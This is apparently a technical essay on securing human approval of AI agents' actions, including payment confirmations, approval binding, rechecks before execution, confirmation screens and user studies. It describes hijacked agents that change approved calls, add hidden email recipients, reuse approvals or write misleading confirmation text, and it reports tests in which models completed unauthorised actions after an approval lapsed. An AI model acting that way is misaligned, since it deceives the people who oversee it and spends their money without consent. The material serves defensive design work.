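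Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) defines two modes for requesting user input. In form mode, the client shows the user a form and passes the answers back to the server. In URL mode, the server gives the client a web address, and the user completes the sensitive step on that page. The protocol's documentation for C# developers (*Elicitation*) lists payments as one use of URL mode. Vercel, a web-hosting company, says what the user enters there never passes through the client.

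A payment confirmation belongs in URL mode because, in form mode, the owner's answer passes through the application that runs the agent. The client also shows whatever question the server wrote. Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's Python toolkit and found that it passes the server's text on unchanged.

URL mode still needs protection against misleading links. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard based on the July 2026 version of elicitation, requires the client to show which site it is about to open, get the user's consent, and offer clear ways to decline and cancel.

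The assistant may be able to reach even a genuine page on a separate site. If it operates a browser in which the owner is logged in to the payment site, it could open the page and press "approve" itself. URL mode keeps the owner's answer away from the client but doesn't prove that she gave it. To prove that, the page would have to require something the assistant can't supply, such as a signature from the passkey on her phone.

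### How CIBA reaches the phone

Another standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), specifies how one service can ask another to obtain a user's approval on a phone. It comes from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, and separates the device on which someone uses a service from the one on which they approve a request. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) predates today's agents and gives examples such as a call centre, a bank branch and a payment terminal.

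In the bookkeeping firm, the harness would take the place of the call centre. It sends a request to an identity provider, the service that checks the owner's identity, without going through her browser. The provider returns a request number and contacts her phone, where she proves who she is and makes her decision. If she agrees, the harness receives a token, a piece of data that authorises the next step, and the request number stops working. If she doesn't, the harness receives an error.

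CIBA lets the harness add a short message, usually a random code, that appears on both devices. If the codes match, the owner knows that the request on her phone belongs to the task on her computer. The code doesn't show what she is paying, and it helps only if she compares it on both devices. According to Gervais, NIST, the US standards institute, no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare codes and approve in its latest digital identity guidelines, because people may approve without comparing them.

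The standard also lets providers guard against unwanted requests by requiring a secret code from the user before contacting the phone. This works at a call centre, but if the assistant asked the owner to type the code into its chat, a compromised agent could read and reuse it. Fernandez and colleagues say that services which have already established a secure connection with the user should generally be able to skip the code, and the firm's harness could be one of them.

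CIBA determines who answers the request and on which device. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the payment details shown on the phone still come from the service making the request, so the owner depends on the harness to supply the right ones. They also note that CIBA produces a bearer token rather than the owner's signature over the payment details. Anyone who holds the token can use it, so the harness must keep it away from the assistant.

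### When nobody answers

If the owner doesn't respond, the payment shouldn't go through. A harness that treated silence as approval would be easiest to exploit while the owner was asleep. The same rule should apply when the phone has no signal, the approval service is down, or the owner closes the app without choosing.

Each request also needs a time limit. CIBA requires one, and the example in its specification uses 120 seconds. That is enough for a customer standing at a bank counter, but not for an owner in a meeting. The bookkeeping firm might keep a request open until the end of the working day, because paying an invoice a few hours late rarely matters. More can change during a longer wait, so the harness should check just before paying that the invoice is still open and that the supplier hasn't replaced it.

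An expired request differs from a refused one because the owner may never have seen it. The harness can list expired requests for her to review when she returns. If she refuses a payment, the assistant shouldn't simply propose the same one again. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway locks out a requester after three refusals. If a system with that rule counted every expired request as a refusal, it could lock out a harmless assistant over a weekend.

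Meanwhile, the assistant can keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as matching receipts to the ledger. For payments that can't wait, like the monthly payroll, it should ask a few days early. The owner could also name a deputy with a separate passkey and a lower payment limit, instead of lending someone her phone. The record should then name the person who approved each payment. Gervais recommends that the record also distinguish a new confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier permission, because the two are different kinds of evidence.

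Another risk is that the assistant may change a call while it waits for approval. The owner may see a request for $1,840 at noon and approve it at five, after the assistant has revised it. Even if the approval comes from the right person through a safe channel, the harness still has to check that the payment it runs is the one she saw.

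## Tying the approval to the exact action

Effect binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action and arguments the user approved. If the agent changes a payment call after the user approves it, the approval no longer matches and the payment doesn't run.

Many approvals aren't tied to an exact action. They might cover a session ("let the agent work until six"), a tool ("allow payments") or the agent's own description of the action ("pay the March invoice"). The software then records that the owner approved something, but not which call she approved, so a misled agent can use her approval for a different payment. An ordinary one-time code from a phone app has the same weakness, because its digits don't depend on the payment.

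### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks in the EU already have to bind approvals in this way, under a rule called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to produce an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

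The European Commission added dynamic linking because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud. The rule doesn't prescribe a technology, and the EBA has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. A one-time password can therefore comply if the bank ties it to the amount and the payee.

Approving the payee and the amount is enough for most bank transfers, but not for everything an agent does. An email also has body text, attachments and perhaps bcc recipients. Even for a payment, the assistant could keep the supplier and the $1,840 but change the invoice number to one that the firm has already paid. The user's approval should therefore cover every argument in the call.

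### From a tool call to a signed approval

Before it stores a call, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway rewrites it in a standard form. A simplified record of the supplier's payment might look like this:

```
{"account":"0044817","amount_usd":1840,"invoice":"2231",
 "payee":"supplier","tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The standard form removes differences that don't matter, such as the order of the arguments or whether the amount is 1840 or 1840.00. To rule out some ambiguous calls, the gateway refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. It also permits at most one amount per call, so the assistant can't hide a large payment by adding a second, negative amount.

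Binding then adds three details to the phone confirmation described earlier:

1. The gateway adds an expiry time to the stored record and computes its digest.
2. The message that the owner's phone signs combines the digest, the reference number and a random one-time number.
3. The gateway marks the request "approved" once it has checked the signature, and changes the mark to "used" when it runs the stored call.

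The digest comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same digest. Changing one digit of the amount changes the digest, so the phone's signature no longer matches.

The one-time number makes every request different. Without it, an old signature might also be valid for a later payment with the same details. The gateway changes the request's status from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible step, so if the assistant submits the same reference number twice at once, only one attempt succeeds.

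An approval can be limited to a single use only if every program that could run the call checks the same record. If the firm had two gateways with separate databases, each could make the payment once. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for recording approvals, warns that a receipt checked offline can't prove that no other program has used the same authorisation.

Storing the call and running only the stored copy provides much of the protection and needs no cryptography. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a simpler system that saves the complete call before asking for approval, then resumes from the saved copy. The owner could show the signature to her bank, and it adds little delay. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and 3.4 to verify the passkey, excluding network delays.

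### What happens when the payment or the file changes

Suppose the owner has approved the $1,840 payment and, separately, sending the auditor a file of March totals, but something changes before the harness runs either call.

| Change after approval | Does the digest change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant substitutes another account number | Yes | Refused |
| The assistant raises the amount to $18,400 | Yes | Refused |
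| The assistant attaches a different file | Yes | Refused |
| Someone edits the approved file but keeps its name | Only if the record covers the file's contents | Otherwise, the edited file goes out |
| The assistant tries to use the approval again | No | Refused, because the approval is marked "used" |
| The supplier withdraws the invoice | No | The payment runs unless the harness checks the invoice again |

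The first two rows apply when the assistant submits the changed details with the old reference number. If it submits only the reference number, the gateway runs the original call.

Tying the approval to a name is weaker than tying it to what the name refers to. If the record contained only "supplier", someone could change the supplier's account number in the firm's register without changing the digest. The harness should therefore look up the account number before requesting approval and include it in the record. For a file, it can include a digest of the contents or send a stored copy.

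*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something that its approval did not cover. In 12 of them, the approval itself was too loose. For example, a product applied permission for a command in one folder to another folder. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as a script that someone rewrote after the user approved it and before it ran. The makers have fixed all 17. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such failures happen in released products but not how common they are.

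### How much binding prevented in tests

Kodathala and colleagues tested what a hijacked agent could do after the user had approved something. When the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, substituting other arguments and reusing an old approval both succeeded every time. Substitution also succeeded every time against a one-time code. Neither attack ever succeeded against the full design.

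Those results follow almost directly from the designs, because without binding, nothing compares the call being executed with the one the user approved. The tests mainly confirm that the gateway's code works as its designers intended. The trusted prompt on the agent's own machine did equally well, so binding doesn't need a signature.

The researchers also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution, however many sessions the attacker opens. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, this guarantee no longer held, but each approval was still tied to its action. A developer needs both protections because neither provides the other.

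### What agent frameworks do by default

In an audit of agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding (whether an approval is tied to the exact action) in eight configurations. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

| Configuration | Result | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen's approval for running code | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the user approved |
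| Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit | Pass | It keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can edit its stored session can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state then contains |
| Agno | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state then contains |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
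| CrewAI's check before a tool call | Fail | Another check can change the arguments after the approval |

The Model Context Protocol's pass is limited because, although its toolkit protects the arguments, the user's answer to an elicitation form isn't tied to any particular action.

Approvals were also not reliably limited to a single use. In five configurations, including OpenAI's, an approved call could run twice if someone restored the agent's saved state to a point before the first run. Only the CrewAI and AutoGen checks prevented this, because they require a new approval for every call. These results apply to the default approval steps, and a careful developer can add the missing protection. But a small firm buying a finished assistant can't easily find out whether its developer did.

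Santos-Grueiro's reading of the approval steps in LangChain and OpenHands suggests that the problem isn't limited to the kits in that audit. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or outside conditions when the tool runs.

An alternative is the action-bound approval design, ADR 0030, in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for controlling agents while they run. The design computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and refuses the action if any check fails. It also doesn't let a language model's opinion replace a required human approval. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested, and it blocked their attempts to change an action after approval.

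The design doesn't include a signature from the approver. It also writes some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so three of five test values would produce a different digest in a checking program written in another language. This mismatch would block a valid approval but wouldn't let a false one through. A harness can avoid the problem by recording amounts as whole cents.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

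Binding an approval to an exact call prevents changes to the call, but circumstances can still change before it runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves paying an invoice before the firm blocks the supplier. The call still matches what the user approved, but it should no longer run.

The remedy is to check again when the action is about to take effect. Santos-Grueiro calls his version commit-time authorization. For the supplier's payment, the harness would confirm that:

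- the owner hasn't withdrawn her approval
- the facts behind it still hold, such as the invoice being open
- any earlier step it depends on is complete
- the payment matches the approved record
- nobody has cancelled the task

All of these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose the owner approves an invoice, the supplier replaces it, and she approves the new version, then withdraws the second approval. A poorly designed harness might check separately whether any approval is still active and whether she ever approved the current version. Both checks would pass, even though the only active approval is for the old invoice. Santos-Grueiro built this case for testing and didn't find it in the published advisories.

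Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. In one of his experiments, the instructions allowed an agent to change a record only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The approval or one of those conditions changed during 36 runs. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in 34. With notice, those counts fell to one, none and 10 respectively. With a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only two unauthorised actions, but Sonnet still completed 22 because it seldom used the tool. In some of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to discover the change, which is a good reason to put the check in the harness.

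Even a check immediately before the action leaves a short gap. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks made separately from the write missed approvals that the user withdrew between the two. A single database can close the gap by checking and writing in one indivisible step. If one service holds the approval and another makes the change, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact action. The user's withdrawal may then take effect only when the reservation expires, so the reservation should last only a few seconds. The complete path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in his measurements, which is negligible compared with the time a person takes to answer.

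In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, an approval later became invalid. Their system stopped the action in 14 of these cases and compensated for it in the other, where it had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the result illustrates the idea more than it measures how often firms would benefit.

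### Which changes should cancel an approval

A harness that cancels an approval after any change will ask the user to approve again far too often. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes stored data that an agent has permission to publish. A routine audit note and a failed quality check both give the data a new version number, but only the failed check makes publishing unsafe. Software that compares version numbers blocks publishing in both cases. To distinguish them, it has to check the facts that determine whether publishing is safe.

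*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) applies this to a customer refund that is waiting for approval. A change to the customer's display name shouldn't matter, but the refund must not run if another worker has already issued it. The proposed method records which facts the agent's decision depends on and rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. The bookkeeping firm could do the same with a short list of facts to check for each tool. Before a payment, the harness would check the invoice's status, its amount and the supplier's account number, but ignore a new logo on the invoice.

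Strict matching of the call itself can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) rechecked both the exact request and the state of the outside service just before execution, and none of 13 deliberate changes led to an unauthorised effect. But the strictest setting reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate test of 864 runs, agents completed nine or ten more harmless tasks under a looser setting, with no unsafe effects observed.

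Requiring an exact match on every detail is a heavy burden for an assistant that handles many small variations. The firm can reduce it by letting the owner approve a maximum where the amount may vary, while still requiring an exact match for the recipient, account number and attachment. The approval is still tied to a fixed record, but that record contains a limit instead of a single amount.

### When the bank's reply gets lost

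Single use is difficult to enforce when the bank's reply to the $1,840 payment never arrives. A retry may pay the supplier twice, as with the lost reply to a text message. Reporting a failure is also risky, because if the owner then approves a replacement, the original payment may still go through, and the supplier would receive $3,680.

Tong and colleagues deal with this by keeping the approval reserved until the outcome is clear. The harness first checks the outcome with the payment service. It may repeat the identical request only if the service detects repeats and returns the original result. It may start a replacement only after the service confirms that the first attempt has not taken effect and no longer can. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another design for checking tool calls, also records a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while its outcome is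 unknown.

Tong and colleagues tried this with two outside services, including the payment company Stripe in its test mode. In 40 trials, they cancelled a first attempt and then ran a replacement, with no duplicates. The method depends on the service having reliable ways to look up and cancel a request. If a bank doesn't have these, the harness should leave the payment marked "uncertain" and ask the owner to check the account before anyone tries again.

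### Exact approval of a harmful action

None of these checks helps if the owner approves the wrong action. If she agrees to send report.csv to the auditor without realising that it contains the raw invoice rows, effect binding ensures that the auditor receives exactly that file. A second check before sending also passes, because neither the file nor her approval has changed. To avoid the mistake, she needs a screen that shows what the file contains.

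## What the person is shown, and whether they notice

Trusted rendering means building the confirmation screen from the real tool call, with code the agent doesn't control. Many products instead show the user the agent's description of the action, which can leave out important details.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owner asks the assistant to email the March totals to the auditor. An injected instruction leads the assistant to add a blind copy, which goes to someone the other recipients can't see. If the assistant writes the confirmation, the owner might get this:

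```
The assistant wants to:
  Email march_totals.pdf to the auditor with the
  subject "March totals", as you asked.

  ( Approve )   ( Refuse )
```

Everything on that screen is true. A screen built from the call would look more like this:

```
SEND EMAIL TO 2 RECIPIENTS
  To:     auditor@example.test    on your list
  Bcc:    records@example.test    NEW, never used before

Subject:     "March totals"
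Attachment:  march_totals.pdf, 1 page    ( Open )
You asked:   "Email the March totals to the auditor"
Undo:        not possible after sending

Written by the assistant, not checked:
  "Email march_totals.pdf to the auditor, as you asked."

  ( Approve )   ( Refuse )
```

Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 language models both kinds of screen for an email to which a compromised agent had added a blind-copy recipient. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the screen built from the call.

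### Keeping the agent's text from distorting the screen

Even a screen built from the call can mislead, because the agent chooses the call's values. A value could contain invisible characters, push something important out of view, or imitate one of the screen's own labels. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a warning and a way to expand them. It also keeps any labels the agent chose in a separate section and names every recipient in the title.

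Two different actions must also never produce the same screen. In a test of the Model Context Protocol's form mode, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. Google's AP2 ties the mandate to the merchant's identifier, but its sample screen shows a name the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same. In the audit of ten agent runtimes, only OpenClaw came with a screen that handles invisible characters and limits length. Developers using the others have to build the display themselves.

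A short approval screen can be accurate and still omit details needed to spot an attack. Some banks' screens show only the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen of that kind with a simulated approver who reads only the prominent fields. The approver let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% with the full screen. The short screen left out an email's subject, its text and any extra recipient.

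### What a good screen contains

For the bookkeeping firm, six items cover most of what the owner needs to judge an action.

| Item | Where the harness gets it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every recipient | The tool call, compared with the allowlist | A hidden copy or a changed account number |
| The content and its origin | The file and the record of how the agent made it | Raw invoice rows in a file of "totals" |
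| The cost, or a ceiling | The provider's rates | A holiday text that costs $200 instead of $4 |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The developer's notes on each tool | A permanent deletion |
| The user's own request and restrictions | A stored copy of what she typed | An action that goes beyond what she asked for |
| The agent's explanation, marked as unverified | The agent | An honest misunderstanding |

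The second and fifth items would have helped with report.csv, the file of raw invoice rows that the agent wanted to send to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues designed a display for cases like this, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, shows the exact transfer, and states in one place what the transfer would do, given the earlier steps. In simplified form, the owner would see:

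```
You said:    "summary totals only"
Action:      send report.csv to the auditor
Effect:      The agent built this file from raw invoice rows.
             Sending it gives those rows to the auditor.
Evidence:    steps 3 and 4    ( Show )
```

The owner has to compare the effect with her own words, since the display doesn't label the transfer a violation. She can open the two steps to check that the statement is right. If the record is incomplete, the display has to show the gap.

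The agent's explanation is the most debatable item on the list. It helps when the agent has made an honest mistake, such as paying Monday's invoice because it missed Tuesday's correction. But a user who trusts the explanation may stop reading the rest. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, the agent falsely claimed to be doing what the user had asked. A simulated approver who compared every detail let 54% of these attacks through when the agent wrote the confirmation screen and 3% when the gateway wrote it. An approver who believed the agent's text let 54% through in both cases, and the rate fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation. Their gateway hides the explanation until the user opens it, which seems a reasonable compromise. For a payment to a new account, it may be better to leave the explanation out.

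### A study with 80 people

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a test of whether their display helps people make better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposed actions, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 actions were harmless, and six would have violated the user's instructions.

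The first display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth, the consequence display, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the proposed action.

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
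|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe actions. By giving them more facts, the log alone reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, which was most of the improvement. Reorganising the same facts reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 points, but this result is much less certain.

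The uncertainty is larger than it would be for 960 independent decisions, because each volunteer made 12 of them and a careful person tends to be careful every time. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between scenarios. The estimated advantage of the consequence display over the log is 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the model, runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The consequence display probably helps, but the study can't rule out that it makes no difference.

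Volunteers who were shown more information also refused more harmless actions. Approval of harmless actions fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the consequence display. The log and the consequence display differed by only two actions, and after adjustment the difference could have been in either direction.

The time saved is slightly better established. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. But both displays were more tiring than the conventional prompt. On a standard workload questionnaire, volunteers gave them average scores of 43.0 and 44.3, compared with 27.3 for the prompt.

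The consequence display did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions with either display, though the groups are too small to be sure that the display makes no difference. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for those cases.

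The study has other limits. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Half the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. The statements on the consequence display were always correct, but in practice they would come from the monitor, which can miss violations. A wrong but confidently worded statement might persuade people to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned. Nobody has yet tested how often reviewers would catch such an error.

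### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model approve an agent's actions in place of a person. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported how well 15 models did this. Because the results are about models rather than people, they can't be used to estimate how often the owner would spot a hidden recipient.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted screen. Individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the screen.

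The low figure for descriptions is weak evidence of how intelligent the models are. When the agent left an extra recipient out of its description, no model refused, because the text contained nothing to object to. Some descriptions of attacks were identical to descriptions of harmless requests. The models refused 96% of the attacks that used a lookalike web address when judging from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. On the trusted screen, the hardest attacks were those that replaced a detail with another plausible one, and the models refused 88% of them.

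When shown the trusted screen, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when shown only the agent's descriptions. Most of these refusals were caused by placeholder text, which the researchers had used in the messages instead of real content and which appeared on the screen but not in the descriptions. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model objected to sending a placeholder. Without those cases, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack the model refused while mentioning a placeholder counted as a miss.

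When the models could also see the real details, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The simulated approver, by contrast, treated everything the agent wrote as true. It is unclear whether the explanation would have as little effect on people.

### Do people notice a changed account number?

The closest evidence about people comes from online banking, where customers have long had to check payment details on a second device. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied this kind of check. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants played customers of a simulated bank and confirmed each payment with a code from a text message. The message also contained the destination account number, which the researchers had altered in some payments.

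Three of the researchers repeat the results in a later paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010). They report that 21% of participants failed to notice that half the digits had changed (iTnews describes this as five or more digits). When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through.

The text messages in this experiment accurately showed the attacker's account number on a separate device, yet many people still confirmed the payment. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) suggests that people see what they expect to see, so someone who expects a familiar account number tends to misread a different one as the familiar one.

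In a later experiment, many participants made a different mistake by checking their device against the wrong source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method as with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and displayed the false number on the bank's confirmation page. Participants who checked their device against that page instead of the invoice saw matching numbers. A majority didn't check at all. People with a technical background were less likely to be deceived.

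The owner could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant has taken a false account number from an email, the same number will appear in its chat message and on her phone. The match shows that nobody changed the payment on its way to the phone, but not that the supplier owns the account. To check that, she has to compare the number with one the assistant didn't supply, such as the number of the account the firm paid last month.

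Software does this comparison better than people do. The harness can store the supplier's previous account number and put "different from the account you paid in February" at the top of the screen. Alzomai and colleagues proposed a similar check for banking, in which the customer photographs the payment details shown on the computer and the phone compares them with the bank's message. Phones at the time could read only 49 of 60 test photographs, but a harness that already has both account numbers can compare them directly.

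Banks can also ask the customer to enter the details again. Many German banks used a separate card reader that computes a code from part of the payment details, which the customer types in. If these don't match the payment the bank received, the code is wrong and the bank stops the payment. Alhanahnah and Chadwick point out that this is failsafe, because a customer's mistake blocks the payment instead of approving it. Their own design displays the details and reads them aloud. In their trials, people accepted fewer subtly altered payments with it than with devices that only display the details, but Alhanahnah and Chadwick concede that the German device may still be preferable.

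This would be too slow for every payment the bookkeeping assistant proposes, but it suits a change to a supplier's account number. The app could ask the owner to phone the supplier and type in the account number she hears, without first showing her the assistant's version. If the two numbers differ, the harness blocks the change.

### The Bybit theft

Attackers who control the confirmation screen can get people to approve a transaction they would otherwise reject. In February 2025, thieves did this to several staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and stole about $1.5 billion, though no AI agent was involved.

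According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer from the company's offline cold wallet to its internet-connected warm wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to sign. They reviewed the transfer on the website of an outside service, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the site's code, so the staff signed a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

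In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator at the analysis firm Chainalysis says the site showed a legitimate transaction. Forensic investigators quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* found that the malicious code specifically targeted Bybit's signers. Rivas and colleagues had to reconstruct what the staff saw from the altered code and public records, so their account is partly inference.

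The staff also had to approve the transaction in their own wallet software or devices, which gave them another chance to notice. But the technical data shown there was not readable to people. Rivas and colleagues compared how the intended and malicious transactions would have looked and concluded that the two were easy to confuse. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of a similar type the month before.

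The signatures were genuine and covered exactly the transaction that ran, so effect binding would not have stopped the theft. Requiring three signatures added little protection, because all three people relied on the same website. A firm that wants a second person to approve large payments should therefore give that person a display that doesn't depend on the same code as the first person's.

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the company needed. A simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers could have described each one in readable terms. They also suggest an automatic check against preset rules, which might have stopped the transaction whatever the staff believed. Similarly, an agent's harness can describe a call to `pay_invoice` in three lines, but it may have no short and accurate way to describe an arbitrary computer command.

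### Whether people read the details

One objection to a detailed screen is that people won't read it. The banking experiments support this, since most of Haupert and Gabert's participants didn't check even an account number. Adding more lines might make things worse by hiding the important one.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe actions and spent longer on each decision, so they must have read at least some of it. However, they knew that judging the actions was their whole task. The participants in the banking experiments had payments to make, as the owner does, and checking was an extra step. The study shows that people can use the details when they pay attention, but it is weak evidence that they will do so at work.

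The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the kind of detail matters more than the amount. A long account number helps only if users compare it with another number, which people do badly. A message such as "New account, different from the one you paid in February" gives them the result of that comparison. The consequence display did something similar with the agent's history, and volunteers read it faster than a log containing the same facts.

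The first screen should therefore start with whatever is unusual about the action or conflicts with the user's request. Details such as the full text of an email can go behind a button, but the harness should never hide a recipient or a cost. For the regular $1,840 payment to the supplier's usual account, three lines are probably enough.

The extra reading time is not a strong argument against the fuller screen when a lot is at stake. Suppose again that one proposed payment in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong one costs the firm $5,000, and that a mistaken refusal costs $5. If the owner performed like the volunteers, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence display would have these effects per question:

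```
extra loss avoided: 0.001 × (75.8% − 45.0%) × $5,000 = $1.54
extra reading time: 17 seconds at $60 an hour        ≈ $0.28
extra refusals:     0.999 × 5.8% × $5                ≈ $0.29
```

The fuller screen costs $0.57 more and saves $1.54, and it pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $1,900. This assumes the owner would be as alert as the volunteers, but half the actions they saw were unsafe, while she would have to approve hundreds of correct payments for each wrong one.

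## How repeated requests wear down attention

Confirmation fatigue is the fall in a person's attention, and so in their catch rate, as they answer more confirmations. The bookkeeping firm's owner may catch half of the wrong payments in January but one in ten by June, when the same confirmations would provide a fifth of the benefit.

Several things could cause the decline. The owner may stop looking closely at a screen that always looks the same. She may expect every payment to be correct because nearly all of them are, decide that reading isn't worth her time, or be in a hurry. These causes usually occur together at work, but they are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

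### A screen that always looks the same

Habituation is an involuntary decrease in response to something after repeated exposure. The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of the first warning a person sees and compares later warnings with it. If a later warning seems to match, the person relies on the stored model instead of looking again.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of fifteen people as they looked at security warnings and ordinary software screens for about half an hour a day on five consecutive workdays. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition within a day. The researchers included new images to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention recovered only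 partly overnight.

People's attention to a repeated warning drops quickly. In Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues' *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, visual processing fell sharply at the second exposure. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people for *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* and found that the response kept falling over six repetitions. Some brain areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary software screens, but the response in those areas faded at a similar rate for both. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures, which is too short to check an account number before approving a request.

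Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people make worse decisions, which brain scans and eye movements don't show. For three weeks, students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. The researchers had built the app store but told the students it was unconnected with the study. They instructed the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or deleting photos. Every student passed a quiz on this rule, and the researchers warned in the instructions that students who broke it too often could lose their course credit.

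The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings per weekday, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at first but only 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both groups had the same instructions and incentives, so the difference is good evidence that the unchanging appearance caused part of the decline.

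In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to these decisions, each additional unchanging warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%, which halves the odds roughly every 26 warnings. An owner who answers ten confirmations a week would reach 26 in less than three weeks. But nothing bad happened when the students installed a risky app, which also gave them a reason to relax, regardless of how the warnings looked. This may explain why even the group with changing warnings became less careful.

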